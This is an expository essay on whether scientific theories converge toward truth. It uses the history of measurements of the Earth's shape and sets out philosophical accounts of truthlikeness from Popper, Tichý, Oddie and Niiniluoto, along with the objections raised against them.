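# Is Scientific Knowledge Converging Toward Truth, and How Would One Tell?

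## What the claim says, with the shape of the Earth as example

Scientists have given up most of the theories their predecessors held. Many people think that each theory was false but less false than the one before, and that the series is heading toward the truth. On this view, usually called convergence toward truth, the gap between what scientists say and how things are shrinks over time, and in the strong version it shrinks to nothing. The view is hard to test, because measuring the gap would require already knowing the truth. Philosophers who defend some form of it mostly call themselves scientific realists. They hold that successful, mature theories are at least approximately true, including what they imply about things nobody can observe. Antirealists hold that a theory's success gives no good reason to believe its claims about such things.

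The best-known popular defence of the claim is Isaac Asimov's essay on the shape of the Earth, *The Relativity of Wrong* (1989). Asimov was answering a letter from a student of English literature, who argued that people in every century have thought they understood the universe and have been wrong, so the one sure thing about modern knowledge is that it is wrong too. Asimov replied that the student treated "wrong" as all or nothing. People who thought the Earth was flat were wrong, and so were people who thought it was a sphere, but anyone who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad is "wronger than both of them put together". He then quantified both errors.

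### Asimov's numbers

He measures curvature by how far the surface falls away from a straight line over one mile. On a flat Earth, it falls 0 miles. On a sphere about 25,000 miles around, the size that the Greek scholar Eratosthenes worked out from the lengths of shadows at different latitudes, it falls 0.000126 of a mile, or about 8 inches. A straight line that touches a sphere of radius R is roughly d²/2R above the surface at a distance d from the point of contact. With d at one mile and R at 3,960 miles, that is 1/7,920 of a mile, which is 8 inches.

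A drop of eight inches in a mile is hard to notice, and Asimov thinks this is why the flat-Earth theory lasted so long. But the drop grows with the square of the distance. After ten miles it is 800 inches, or 67 feet, and a navigator who ignores it on an ocean crossing will get lost.

The Earth is not a perfect sphere either, because its spin makes it bulge at the equator, giving it the shape of an oblate spheroid. Asimov gives its diameter as 12,755 km through the equator and 12,711 km through the poles. The difference of 44 km is about a third of one percent of the equatorial diameter. He concludes that the curvature varies from 7.973 to 8.027 inches per mile.

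Those two figures are 8 inches minus and plus a third of one percent, a shortcut that is slightly off because the curvature of a spheroid along a north-south line varies by about three times its flattening. The modern dimensions of the Earth give about 7.967 inches at the poles and 8.047 at the equator, so the sphere is wrong by up to 0.05 of an inch per mile where Asimov has 0.03. His argument still holds, since the step from flat to sphere was a correction of 8 inches per mile and the step from sphere to spheroid was a correction of a few hundredths of an inch. In 1958 data from the satellite Vanguard I showed that the southern half of the bulge is a little fatter than the northern half. Newspapers reported that the Earth was pear-shaped, but the departure from a spheroid was a matter of yards, and Asimov puts the change in curvature in the millionths of an inch per mile.

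He concludes that old theories are better described as incomplete than as wrong, and that nobody needs to worry that the Earth will turn out to be a cube next century.

### Why the Earth is an easy case

Everything in this example favors the claim of convergence. Only one quantity is at issue, everybody agrees on the scale, and the answer is now known so well that we can calculate the errors of earlier answers by subtraction. Even under these conditions, the history is rougher than Asimov's three-step account.

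Isaac Newton concluded from theory that the Earth is a spheroid flattened at the poles. As Goriely (2026) explains in a Gresham College lecture, Newton imagined two canals running to the centre of the Earth, one from the pole and one from the equator. Rotation lightens the water in the equatorial canal, so the two columns balance only if the polar one is slightly shorter. Newton put the flattening, the difference between the equatorial and polar radii divided by the equatorial radius, at about 1/230. But the Paris astronomer Jacques Cassini had surveys of France that indicated the opposite, an Earth stretched at the poles.

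The French Academy sent two expeditions to settle the dispute, one to what is now Ecuador and one to the border of Sweden and Finland. According to NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, they measured the north-south curvature of the ground. Where the ground is flatter, a traveller has to go further north or south to change latitude by one degree. On modern figures, a degree is about 110.6 km long at the equator and 111.7 km near the poles. Newton's side won, but Pierre Louis Maupertuis's estimate of the flattening from the northern expedition, 1/191, was further from the modern value than Newton's had been.

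| Year | Who | Flattening | Error against the modern value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Newton | Believers in a perfect sphere | 0 | −100% |
| 1687 | Newton, from theory | 1/230 | +30% |
| 1738 | Maupertuis, northern expedition | 1/191 | +56% |
| 1799 | French commission on weights and measures | 1/334 | −11% |
| 1841 | Bessel | 1/299.15 | −0.3% |
| 1880 | Clarke | 1/293.47 | +1.6% |
| 1906 | Helmert | 1/298.3 | −0.01% |
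| 1924 | International standard (Hayford's value) | 1/297 | +0.4% |
| 1984 | WGS 84, the standard behind GPS | 1/298.257 | 0, by construction |

The errors shrink by a factor of thousands over three centuries, which is a clear example of convergence. But several later values were less accurate than earlier ones, including the one the international union of geodesists adopted in 1924.

The last row shows zero because the table uses the modern value as the truth, not because the 1984 value is known to be exactly right. Using it this way is safe enough here. Geodesists now give the flattening as 0.335281 percent, give or take one in the last digit, and even Helmert's value differs from that by almost fifty times the stated margin. Any remaining error in the modern value can hardly change the ranking of the older ones, provided that the stated margin is right.

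Even describing the Earth's shape with a single quantity is partly a convenience. The true figure of the Earth is the geoid, the surface the oceans would take if they lay still, and it departs from the best-fitting spheroid by up to about 100 metres in either direction. It also changes over time. Adrien (2026), in *La Terre devient plus ronde… mais sa gravité indique l’inverse*, reports that two ways of tracking the change currently give apparently opposite trends, with the planet growing rounder by one measure and less round judging by its gravity. This is not a serious problem for geodesists, because the drifts are tiny. Still, "the shape of the Earth" can refer to more than one thing, and in other sciences people often cannot settle which thing is at issue.

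### Ideas that the claim runs together

**Precision and accuracy.** Precision is how closely repeated measurements agree with one another. Accuracy is how close they come to the true value. Ohnesorge (2026), in *What shape is the Earth?*, describes a nineteenth-century survey that took four decades and followed a line of longitude from the Black Sea to the Arctic. Friedrich Georg Wilhelm von Struve and his colleagues used 258 linked triangles, measured the angles repeatedly, and laid standard rods end to end hundreds of times to fix the lengths of ten sides. They gave the result as 2,821.833 km. Repetition averages out random errors but does not correct for a rod that is slightly too long. A rod too long by one part in ten thousand would have made the measured arc about 280 metres too short, and the result would have looked just as precise.

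An estimate can also be accurate without being very precise. The Greek scholar Posidonius estimated the Earth's circumference using the wrong distance between Rhodes and Alexandria and the false assumption that one city lay due north of the other. According to Hunter College's *Determining the earth's size*, these errors cancelled out and his estimate was fairly close.

Let dₙ be the distance between the nth theory in a series and the truth. The theories improve steadily if dₙ₊₁ is always smaller than dₙ, and they converge in the strong sense if dₙ goes to zero. Neither implies the other. If dₙ = 1 + 1/n, a science improves at every step forever, but its distance from the truth never drops below 1. Conversely, estimates of the Earth's flattening have closed in on the true value even though some were worse than the ones before.

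Asimov's evidence concerns a different quantity, the size of the correction from each theory to the next, which he shows to be shrinking. Of the quantities discussed here, it is the only one we can compute without knowing the truth. But shrinking corrections don't guarantee convergence to the truth. If we start at 1 and add 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4, and so on, the corrections shrink toward zero while the total grows without bound. Values can also settle on a wrong answer because every instrument shares a fault. Small recent corrections are a sign of closeness to the truth only if no large correction is still to come, and the literature student doubted this condition.

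Asimov's answer to the student is that an old theory would never have lasted if it had needed more than a small refinement. This is a good argument about observable results, because a theory whose predictions were badly off by the standards of its day would have run into trouble early. It is a much weaker argument about whatever the theory posits to explain those results.

Scientists can agree on a value that is far from the truth. In the second century, Claudius Ptolemy revised the circumference of the Earth down to a figure nearly 28 percent too small. According to Hunter College's account, his figure was used throughout the Renaissance because of his reputation in geography and mapmaking, and Columbus probably planned his voyage with it. So for well over a thousand years, many geographers agreed on a value much less accurate than the one Eratosthenes had reached four centuries before Ptolemy.

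People who work on measurement tell a story about this. A retired sea captain in Zanzibar fires a gun every day at noon, going by a watch he sets to the clock in the watchmaker's window. The watchmaker sets that clock by the captain's gun. The gun and the clock always agree, but both could be hours off.

Measured numbers, predictions and accounts of what exists might each converge toward truth without the others doing so. The flattening of the Earth is a measured number. A prediction is a claim about what an observer will find, such as where Mars will be on a given night, and its error can be checked that night. An account of what exists is a claim about what the world contains and how it works, and there is no obvious scale for measuring how close such an account is to the truth.

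Asimov moves from one to another without saying so. He treats the change from an Earth-centred to a Sun-centred planetary system as one more refinement, a better way to calculate the motions of the planets. That is fair if the systems are judged by where they place the planets in the sky. But the change also reversed the account of which body is moving, and the difference between "the Earth stands still" and "the Earth goes round the Sun" can't be measured in inches. The same is true, less dramatically, of his main example. The curvature of a flat Earth and a spherical one differs by only about eight inches per mile, but a flat Earth either goes on forever or has an edge, as he notes, and a sphere does neither.

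A harder case comes from optics. Augustin Fresnel derived equations for how much light a surface reflects while assuming that light travels through an ether, a medium filling space. James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic theory later reproduced the equations, so their predictions survived even though physicists eventually dropped the ether, which had been a large part of Fresnel's account of what exists.

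### Convergent realism

Philosophers who believe that accounts of what exists are converging hold a view called convergent realism. The standard statement of it comes, oddly, from an opponent. The American philosopher Larry Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, set out five theses in order to attack them, drawing mainly on Hilary Putnam, Richard Boyd and William Newton-Smith. He conceded that probably no realist accepts every one. The first three carry the content:

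- **R1.** Theories in the mature sciences are typically approximately true, and newer theories are closer to the truth than older ones about the same subject.
- **R2.** The terms in those theories refer, which is to say that something in the world answers to them. "Atom" refers. "Phlogiston", the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things gave off, does not.
- **R3.** New theories preserve the relations found in the old ones, and the things the old ones appeared to be about. An old theory becomes a limiting case, whose results the new theory reproduces under special conditions such as low speed.

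The remaining two theses are that new theories should explain why their predecessors worked, and that the full set of theses best explains why science succeeds at all. Laudan's case against the full set relies on successful theories that were later abandoned.

R1 contains two claims, that theories are approximately true now and that they are getting truer. Someone could accept the second and deny the first, on the grounds that physics is improving but has a very long way to go. R1 also presupposes that one false theory can be closer to the truth than another, and it is not at all obvious what that means outside cases like the flattening of the Earth.

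R2 is less demanding than it looks, because Putnam interpreted reference generously. He counted John Dalton's "atom" as referring even though Dalton believed many false things about atoms. Putnam relied on a theory of how words refer to things, which Saul Kripke proposed for names and Putnam extended to scientific terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* gives the example of electricity. Scientists introduce the word for whatever causes certain effects, and the word keeps referring to that cause however badly they describe it. Convergent realists need something like this theory, because if each generation's "electricity" were a different subject, later theories could not be closer to the truth about the same thing. But a term can refer while most of the theory around it is false, so R2 alone guarantees very little truth.

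R3 is the easiest to check, since a historian can compare the old equations with the new ones and see whether one set follows from the other. This can be done without knowing whether either set is true, so it does not establish that either is.

### Two ways of denying it

The argument in the student's letter was an old one. Leo Tolstoy wrote in 1893 that scientific discoveries regularly come to be admitted as mistakes, and concluded that later generations would see some of his own century's learning the same way. Parisian intellectuals were then arguing about the "bankruptcy of science". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two eminent French scientists, Charles Richet and Marcelin Berthelot, replied that scientists had never promised to reveal the inner nature of things, only to describe phenomena and the laws that connect them, and that they had done so.

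Bas van Fraassen gave this modest view its most influential modern form in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He holds that science aims at empirically adequate theories, meaning that everything they imply about observable things and events is true. A scientist who accepts a theory need only believe that it is empirically adequate, and can do science well without believing or denying that unobservable things such as electrons exist. Van Fraassen counts something as observable if a person in the right place could perceive it unaided. The moons of Jupiter are observable in this sense, since an astronaut close enough could see them.

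The shape of the Earth also counts as observable by that standard. Van Fraassen could therefore accept every number in Asimov's essay without conceding anything to convergent realism, because nothing in the series from flat to spheroid concerns the unobservable. The essay answers the literature student fairly well but does little to settle the philosophers' dispute. Van Fraassen's own aim for science, empirical adequacy, goes beyond the data already collected. It covers all observable events, including future ones and ones nobody happened to look at, so no one can directly check whether science is getting closer to it either.

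Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian, made a different objection in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He agreed that science progresses, in that later theories solve more problems and predict more exactly, and he thought an observer could usually tell which of two theories came later. But he denied that science progresses toward a goal. He compared it to evolution as Darwin described it, in which natural selection produced increasingly elaborate organisms from simple beginnings without approaching any planned result. Scientists choosing among rival theories might likewise move steadily away from primitive starting points without moving toward a truth.

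In a postscript to the second edition of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn saw "no coherent direction of ontological development" in the succession from Aristotle to Newton to Einstein, meaning no steady trend in what exists according to the theories. In some important respects, he thought, Einstein's general relativity is closer to Aristotle's physics than either is to Newton's.

A realist can reply that a zigzag is compatible with a trend. Estimates of the Earth's flattening zigzagged too, and Clarke's in 1880 was further off than Bessel's in 1841. But we can see the trend in those estimates because their errors are numbers. To give the same reply about accounts of what exists, the realist would have to explain how to measure the distance between two accounts, and between each account and the world.

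We can't make that comparison directly, because we have no separate access to the truth. Suppose a Renaissance geographer trusted Ptolemy's figure of 180,000 stadia for the Earth's circumference (the stadion was a Greek unit of length). Judged by that figure, Eratosthenes' estimate of 252,000 was 40 percent too high, Posidonius' 240,000 was 33 percent too high, and Ptolemy's was exactly right. The estimates would have seemed to converge on the truth, but Ptolemy's number is 28 percent too small. Measuring past estimates against the current one always makes the current one look perfect. People who want to know whether science is converging have therefore had to use indirect signs: a definition of closeness to the truth that can be estimated from evidence, shrinking prediction errors, whether old error bars contained the later values, whether repeated studies find the same thing, successful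 predictions of things nobody had built into the theory, the parts of old theories that survive, agreement among independent methods, and theorems about what unlimited evidence would force everyone to believe.

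## Defining "closer to the truth"

Geodesists can rank old estimates of the Earth's flattening by subtracting each from the modern value. This method doesn't work for whole theories, such as Newton's theory of gravity, so anyone who thinks that theories are converging on the truth has to explain what "closer" means for a theory.

Many scientists and philosophers believe that inquiry aims at truth, that it has made progress, and that present theories are probably false in some respect, as earlier ones were. Philosophers call the last belief fallibilism. If no false theory were closer to the truth than another, a series of false theories could not make progress toward it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001), Graham Oddie and Gustavo Cevolani conclude that anyone who holds all three beliefs must accept that some falsehoods are closer to the truth than others.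 This closeness is usually called truthlikeness, or verisimilitude.

Everyday judgments seem to support the idea that some claims are closer to the truth than others. The Sun has eight planets, and someone who thinks it has nine is less wrong than someone who thinks it has nine billion. True statements can also differ in this way, since "between seven and nine planets" is closer to the whole truth than "zero or more planets". A false statement can arguably be closer to the truth than a true one. "There are nine planets" is false and "the number of planets is not nine" is true, but the false statement gives a much better idea of the solar system.

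Neither truth alone nor information alone captures these judgments. Ilkka Niiniluoto, a Finnish philosopher who has worked on truthlikeness since the 1970s, explains why in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Scientific Progress*. If scientists cared only about believing truths, they would do best to believe only what is certain, such as the logical truth "electrons exist or they don't", and weakening any uncertain theory would count as progress. If they cared only about information, measured by how many possibilities a theory rules out, they could improve any false theory by adding more falsehoods to it. Replacing a precise wrong answer with the precise right one would gain them nothing, because both rule out the same number of possibilities. In 1967 the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a weighted sum of truth and information, but his formula gives all precise wrong answers the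 same score, so an answer of nine planets ties with one of nine billion.

### Popper's definition

The philosopher Karl Popper, best known for arguing that scientists can refute theories but never verify them, was the first to attempt a definition. His early work made progress look rather bleak, like a growing pile of refuted theories. As Johansson (2016) recalls in *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness*, Popper wanted to be able to say that Einstein's theory of gravity is false but nearer to the truth than Newton's.

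His definition, which he published in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), relies on the consequences of a theory, meaning every statement that follows from it logically. Even a false theory has some true consequences. If there were nine planets, there would be more than five, which is true, and the number would be odd, which is false. Popper's proposal was that theory A is at least as close to the truth as theory B if two conditions hold:

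- every true consequence of B is also a consequence of A;
- every false consequence of A is also a consequence of B.

Theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A has all of B's true consequences, B has all of A's false consequences, and either A has a true consequence that B lacks or B has a false consequence that A lacks.

This works well for true theories. The more a true theory implies, the closer it is to the truth, so the whole truth ranks highest and logical truths rank lowest because they imply nothing about the world. Popper also saw that closeness to the truth differs from probability. Among true theories, those closer to the truth are less probable. A theory that implies more has more ways of being wrong, so the whole truth is the least probable true theory.

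### The Tichý-Miller theorem

In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that Popper's definition never ranks one false theory above another, so it cannot make the comparisons he devised it for.

A weather example shows how the proof works. Suppose today is hot, rainy and windy. Forecast A, "cold, rainy and windy", has one mistake, and forecast B, "cold, dry and windy", has two. A should count as closer to the truth.

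A has the true consequence "it is rainy", which B lacks. But A also implies the falsehood "it is cold", so it implies the false statement "it is cold and rainy". B does not imply this statement, because it does not imply "it is rainy". So A has a false consequence that B lacks, and Popper's second condition fails.

Oddie and Cevolani (2022) give the general argument in *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails*. Let *a* be any truth that A implies and B does not, and let *f* be any falsehood that A implies. (A must imply at least one, since A is false.) Then "*a* and *f*" is false, and A implies it. B can't imply it, because then B would imply *a*. So adding a new truth to a false theory always adds a new falsehood too.

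The other half of the proof concerns removing falsehoods. B implies the falsehood "it is dry", which A avoids. B therefore also implies "it is hot or dry", which is true because it is hot. A does not imply this, because its forecast is cold and rainy. So B has a true consequence that A lacks, and Popper's first condition fails as well.

In general, let *g* be a falsehood that B implies and A does not, and let *f* again be a falsehood that A implies. Logicians count "if *f* then *g*" as false only when *f* is true and *g* is false, so here it is true because *f* is false. B implies this conditional because B implies *g*. A does not, because A implies *f*, so implying the conditional would make it imply *g* as well. So a false theory that lacks one of B's falsehoods also lacks one of B's truths.

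So A and B can't be ranked, and neither can Newton's theory and Einstein's if both are false. A false theory also can't rank above a true one, however empty the true one is, so Newtonian mechanics can't rank above "it will rain tomorrow or it won't". Miller (1977), in *On Distance from the Truth as a True Distance*, described Popper's theory as vacuous.

If we compared theories only by their true consequences, as Popper was tempted to do, then of two false theories, the one that implies more would always be closer to the truth. "There are nine planets, all made of green cheese" would be closer than "there are nine planets", since it has extra true consequences such as "either there are not nine planets or they are all made of green cheese". Philosophers call this the child's play objection, because a child could improve any false theory by adding a claim to it.

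According to Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025), Popper eventually responded that the intuitive idea of truthlikeness is enough without a precise definition. Johansson defends a version of this view, in which truthlikeness is an informal comparison that we need in order to make sense of the history of science. I find this hard to accept as an answer to Kuhn. Intuitively, the claim that there are nine planets is closer to the truth than the claim that there are nine billion. But Kuhn's intuition was that Einstein's physics is in some important respects closer to Aristotle's than to Newton's, and an informal notion gives a realist no way to show that he was wrong about the direction of scientific change.

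Fine (2019), in *Some Remarks on Popper's Qualitative Criterion of Verisimilitude*, defends Popper's definition as a Pareto criterion, a rule that covers only the clear cases, in which one option does better on some count and worse on none. That seems a fair reading of Popper's two conditions. But if every logical consequence counts, the theorem shows that no pair of false theories is such a case.

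### Counting mistakes

Tichý's 1974 paper also sketched a replacement, and Risto Hilpinen reached a similar idea independently. Both looked at how much the possible states of the world resemble the actual one, instead of counting consequences.

In the weather example, the three yes-or-no questions are whether it is hot, whether it is rainy and whether it is windy. They allow eight possible states, or "worlds". A world's distance from the truth is the number of questions on which the two differ. If it is in fact hot, rainy and windy, one world is at distance 0, three are at distance 1, three are at distance 2, and the cold, dry, still world is at distance 3.

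A forecast that answers all three questions picks out a single world, so its distance is its number of mistakes. A forecast that leaves a question open is harder to score, because it allows several worlds. "Cold" allows four worlds, with 1, 2, 2 and 3 mistakes. Tichý and Oddie take the average, which is 2.0.

Niiniluoto's rival measure averages two numbers. The first is the distance from the truth to the closest world the forecast allows, which shows how near the forecast comes to being true. The second is the sum of the distances of all the worlds it allows, which grows as the forecast gets vaguer. For "cold", the closest world has 1 mistake and the sum is 8, so the result is 4.5. On both measures, a lower score means the forecast is closer to the truth.

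| Forecast | True? | Mistakes in each world it allows | Average measure | Niiniluoto's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy, windy | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hot, rainy | Yes | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hot, rainy, still | No | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Hot | Yes | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Hot, dry | No | 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Cold | No | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Cold, dry, windy | No | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Cold, dry | No | 2, 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
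| Cold, dry, still | No | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| No forecast at all | Yes | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 1.5 | 6.0 |

(The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints averages of 1.3 for "hot" and 1.7 for "cold". These look like slips, since the four worlds in each case average 1.0 and 2.0.)

Unlike Popper's definition, both measures can rank one false forecast closer to the truth than another, and a false forecast closer than no forecast at all. For example, "cold, rainy, windy" scores 1 and "cold, dry, windy" scores 2. The false forecast "hot, rainy, still" ranks closer to the truth than making no forecast, even though making no forecast can't be wrong.

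The two measures rank "cold, dry" and "cold, dry, still" differently. On the average measure, adding "still" makes the forecast worse, from 2.5 to 3.0, because it only adds a third mistake. On Niiniluoto's measure, it makes the forecast better, from 3.5 to 3.0, because the loss in accuracy is smaller than the gain from being specific. Most people's intuitions probably favour the average measure here.

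Niiniluoto objects in turn that the average measure sometimes counts a move from a true theory to a stronger true theory as a step backwards, when he thinks it must count as progress. Suppose someone believes, truly, that the number of planets is either 8 or somewhere from 10 to 20. The average distance of these answers from the truth is 6.4. If the person then correctly rules out 10 to 16, leaving "8, or 17 to 20", the average rises to 8.4. Defenders of the average reply that it should rise, since the person has ruled out the wrong answers nearest the truth and kept the farthest. But if the person goes on to rule out 17, 18 and 19, leaving "8 or 20", the nearer wrong answers have again been removed and the farthest kept, yet the average falls to 6.

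The two measures can disagree only about theories that leave some questions open. Real theories do, and they differ in which questions they leave open. Newton declined to offer a cause of gravity, while Einstein attributed it to the curvature of spacetime. Any comparison of such theories therefore depends partly on how much credit a theory should get for giving an answer.

Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner, who prefer an approach closer to Popper's, think the main defect of the likeness approach is that even if everybody agreed on the distances between worlds, there would be many ways to extend them to theories and "apparently no objective way to decide between them". They continue to count consequences but leave out contrived ones such as "cold and rainy". In its basic form, though, their method ranks every falsehood below every truth.

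Cevolani and Festa (2018), in *A partial consequence account of truthlikeness*, also started from Popper's idea that a theory should carry much true information and little false information. They counted only basic facts such as "it is hot", and gave a theory partial credit for making a basic fact more likely without implying it. For example, "hot or rainy" makes both "it is hot" and "it is rainy" more likely but implies neither. Encouragingly, their measure turned out to be equivalent to the average measure, which Tichý and Oddie had reached by a completely different route.

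Even when two answers are precise, which one is closer to the truth can depend on background knowledge. Mărginean (2026), in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, gives the example of a house where everyone is able-bodied and there are 90 human legs. An estimate of 91 is numerically closer than 94, but only 94 is a possible total for a group of able-bodied people. Mărginean doubts that any single formula will fit all such judgments.

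### Minnesotan and arizonan weather

Miller also raised a deeper objection to any method that counts mistakes. The number of mistakes in a theory depends on the vocabulary used to state it.

Suppose some people have no words for rain or wind. They describe the weather by saying whether it is hot, whether it is "minnesotan" and whether it is "arizonan". Minnesotan means either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and arizonan means either hot and windy or cold and still. With these three words they can describe all eight combinations of hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still, just as we can.

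| | In our words | Mistakes | In their words | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Hot, rainy, windy | 0 | Hot, minnesotan, arizonan | 0 |
| Forecast A | Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 3 |
| Forecast B | Cold, dry, windy | 2 | Cold, minnesotan, not arizonan | 2 |
| Forecast C | Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, minnesotan, arizonan | 1 |

Their language reverses the ranking of the three forecasts, so forecast A goes from best to worst and forecast C from worst to best. But each forecast rules out the same worlds in both languages, and whether it is true doesn't depend on the language.

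Speakers of the other language can define "rainy" as "hot if and only if minnesotan" and "windy" as "hot if and only if arizonan", just as we define "minnesotan" and "arizonan" in terms of "hot", "rainy" and "windy". The definitions are symmetrical, so logic alone gives no reason to prefer ours or to treat "rainy" as a simple property and "minnesotan" as an artificial compound.

The problem also arises for numerical estimates when there is more than one quantity. Suppose two cities are both at 10 degrees. One forecaster says 11 and 9, and is off by 1 in each city. Another says 12 and 12, and is off by 2 in each. The first looks better. But the same weather can be described by two other numbers, the first temperature minus the second, and twice the first temperature minus the second. The true values are then 0 and 10. The first forecaster's figures become 2 and 13, and the second's become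 0 and 12, so the second forecaster is now closer on both. No information is lost, because the two temperatures can be calculated from the new pair. The problem did not arise for the Earth's flattening, but only because that is a single quantity.

A realist wants closeness to the truth to be a fact about the theory and the world. Truthlikeness would be no use to a realist if the truthlikeness of Newton's theory changed whenever a physicist rewrote it with different basic quantities. There are two main replies to this objection.

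**Some properties are more natural than others.** On this view, rain and wind are real features of the world, while "minnesotan" is a gerrymandered combination of such features. Mistakes should be counted in a vocabulary of natural properties. The philosopher David Armstrong held that science discovers which properties are genuine, so our best guess would be those named by the basic terms of our best fundamental physics. Britton argues in *The problem of verisimilitude and counting partially identical properties* that some metaphysical commitment of this kind is unavoidable.

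This reply makes truthlikeness harder to estimate, because we need to know which properties are genuine before we can say whether evidence favours one theory over another. Suppose we learn only that it is rainy. If rain is one of the genuine properties, we can conclude that forecast A is closer to the truth than forecast B, because the two differ only on rain and A got it right. If "minnesotan" is the genuine property, we can't conclude this, and B may well be closer. We may also have evidence about which properties are genuine, such as which ones take part in causes and effects, and could then assign probabilities to the candidates. But if we take the list of genuine properties from current physics, we are using current physics to measure its predecessors. Theories that used similar concepts will then tend to look close to the truth, even if current physics has the wrong list.

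Tichý replied in 1978 that the two languages do not express the same propositions. In our language, "hot, rainy, windy" and "cold, rainy, windy" are neighbours, because they differ on one question. Their supposed translations, "hot, minnesotan, arizonan" and "cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan", are opposites, because they differ on all three. Tichý's side holds that a possibility is partly defined by which other possibilities are next to it. On this view, a pair of neighbours can't be identical to a pair of opposites, so at least one of the translations must be wrong and the reversal is not a contradiction.

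It is sometimes reasonable to treat a change of vocabulary as a change of subject. When astronomers redefined "planet" in 2006, "there are nine planets" became false, although Pluto itself had not changed. But the reply has implausible consequences if applied generally. Physicists can formulate classical mechanics with either mass and position or mass and momentum as the basic quantities, and they normally regard the results as one theory. The reply might require them to count two. It might also imply that theories realists want to compare, such as Newton's and Einstein's, have different subjects because they use "mass" differently.

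It also has an odd consequence for two groups of forecasters who live through the same hot, rainy, windy day and gather corresponding evidence. One group concludes "cold, rainy, windy" and is close to the truth, while the other concludes "cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan" and is as far from the truth as possible. A realist who denies that both verdicts are equally good has to hold that one of the languages is better, which is the first reply again. I think realists therefore need the first reply, and its problems are problems for the whole approach.

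In *Optimistic Realism about Scientific Progress*, Niiniluoto denies that there is one ideal language. He compares rival theories by their distance from the complete truth as stated in a language rich enough to express both. This is a good answer to Kuhn, who doubted whether it helps to imagine "some one full, objective, true account of nature". We can compare two theories without measuring their distance to a final theory, just as we can see that 7 is further along the number line than 5 without measuring the distance to infinity. But Niiniluoto's approach doesn't settle the weather case, because if we pool the two vocabularies and count mistakes over all five conditions (hot, rainy, windy, minnesotan and arizonan), forecasts A, B and C make three mistakes each.

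### Estimating closeness without knowing the truth

Even if philosophers agreed on a measure and a vocabulary, they would still have a problem using them, because we calculated every distance above by assuming that we already knew the weather. Several critics have argued that we don't need truthlikeness if we can find out the truth, and that if we can't, we also can't find out how truthlike our theories are.

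Learning a new truth does not always bring us closer to the whole truth, because some of our existing beliefs may be false. Suppose somebody believes that the number of planets is either 7 or 100. They then learn, correctly, that there are more than 7, and conclude that there are 100. The old belief included an answer that was off by only 1, while the new one is off by 92. On the average measure, the distance from the truth has gone from 46.5 to 92, and on Niiniluoto's measure from 47 to 92, even though the person learned only a truth and made no error in reasoning.

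Learning a new truth is guaranteed to bring beliefs closer to the truth only under narrow conditions. On the average measure, for instance, this is guaranteed if the existing beliefs are all true and the new truth is a basic one, such as "it is rainy". But fallibilists can't assume that their existing beliefs are all true.

A more promising response is to estimate. We can't see a coin's bias directly, but we can estimate it from a run of tosses, and Niiniluoto proposed in 1977 that we treat truthlikeness in the same way. List the possible complete truths C₁, C₂ and so on. Work out how truthlike theory A would be if each of them were the actual truth, which we can write as TL(A | Cᵢ). Then take the average, weighting each possibility by its probability on the evidence e:

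E[TL(A | e)] = Σᵢ TL(A | Cᵢ) × P(Cᵢ | e)

The result is A's expected truthlikeness. For example, an astronomer might be certain that there are between 0 and 20 planets but unsure how many. Given the evidence, the astronomer assigns a probability of 0.6 to 8 planets, 0.3 to 9 and 0.1 to 10. If an answer's truthlikeness is defined as 1 minus one-twentieth of its average distance from the truth, an answer off by one planet scores 0.95.

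| Answer | Probability | Score if the truth is 8 | If it is 9 | If it is 10 | Expected truthlikeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.975 |
| 9 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.965 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.925 |
| Between 0 and 20 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

For the answer 8, the sum is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.975. The astronomer is sure that 7 is wrong and that "between 0 and 20" is right, yet 7 scores far better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Expected Truthlikeness* makes the same point using today's knowledge that the number is not 7, since 7 is still as close as a wrong answer can get. This lets a fallibilist say that scientists can be certain a theory is false, because it contains idealizations such as frictionless planes, and still have grounds for thinking it close to the truth.

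Niiniluoto distinguishes two kinds of progress. Real progress is an increase in actual truthlikeness, whether or not anybody notices. Estimated progress, the only kind we can check, is an increase in expected truthlikeness given the evidence available at the time.

Combining closeness with probability is harder when we grade all of a person's probabilities after the truth is known. The usual Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities and the truth values, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It gives someone certain that there are 9 planets the same penalty as someone certain that there are 9 billion. Oddie proved in 2019 that, on weak assumptions, no score can both reward near misses and be "proper", meaning that people never expect a better score from probabilities other than their own. Mărginean tries to avoid this result by restricting which statements enter the score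 and setting the weights once the truth is known. But the weights in Mărginean's worked case put no penalty on probability given to the nearest wrong answers, so a person certain of one near miss ties with a person split evenly between two, although Mărginean wanted the first to do better.

Laudan raised the most serious objection to expected truthlikeness. He pointed out that it depends on the evidence and concepts people happen to have, and need not be related to actual closeness to the truth, to which we have no access. Niiniluoto had shown that a theory's success in tests and its estimated truthlikeness, both of which scientists can inspect, rise together. He then suggested that successful theories keep succeeding because they really are close to the truth. Laudan thought this confused estimated truthlikeness with actual truthlikeness.

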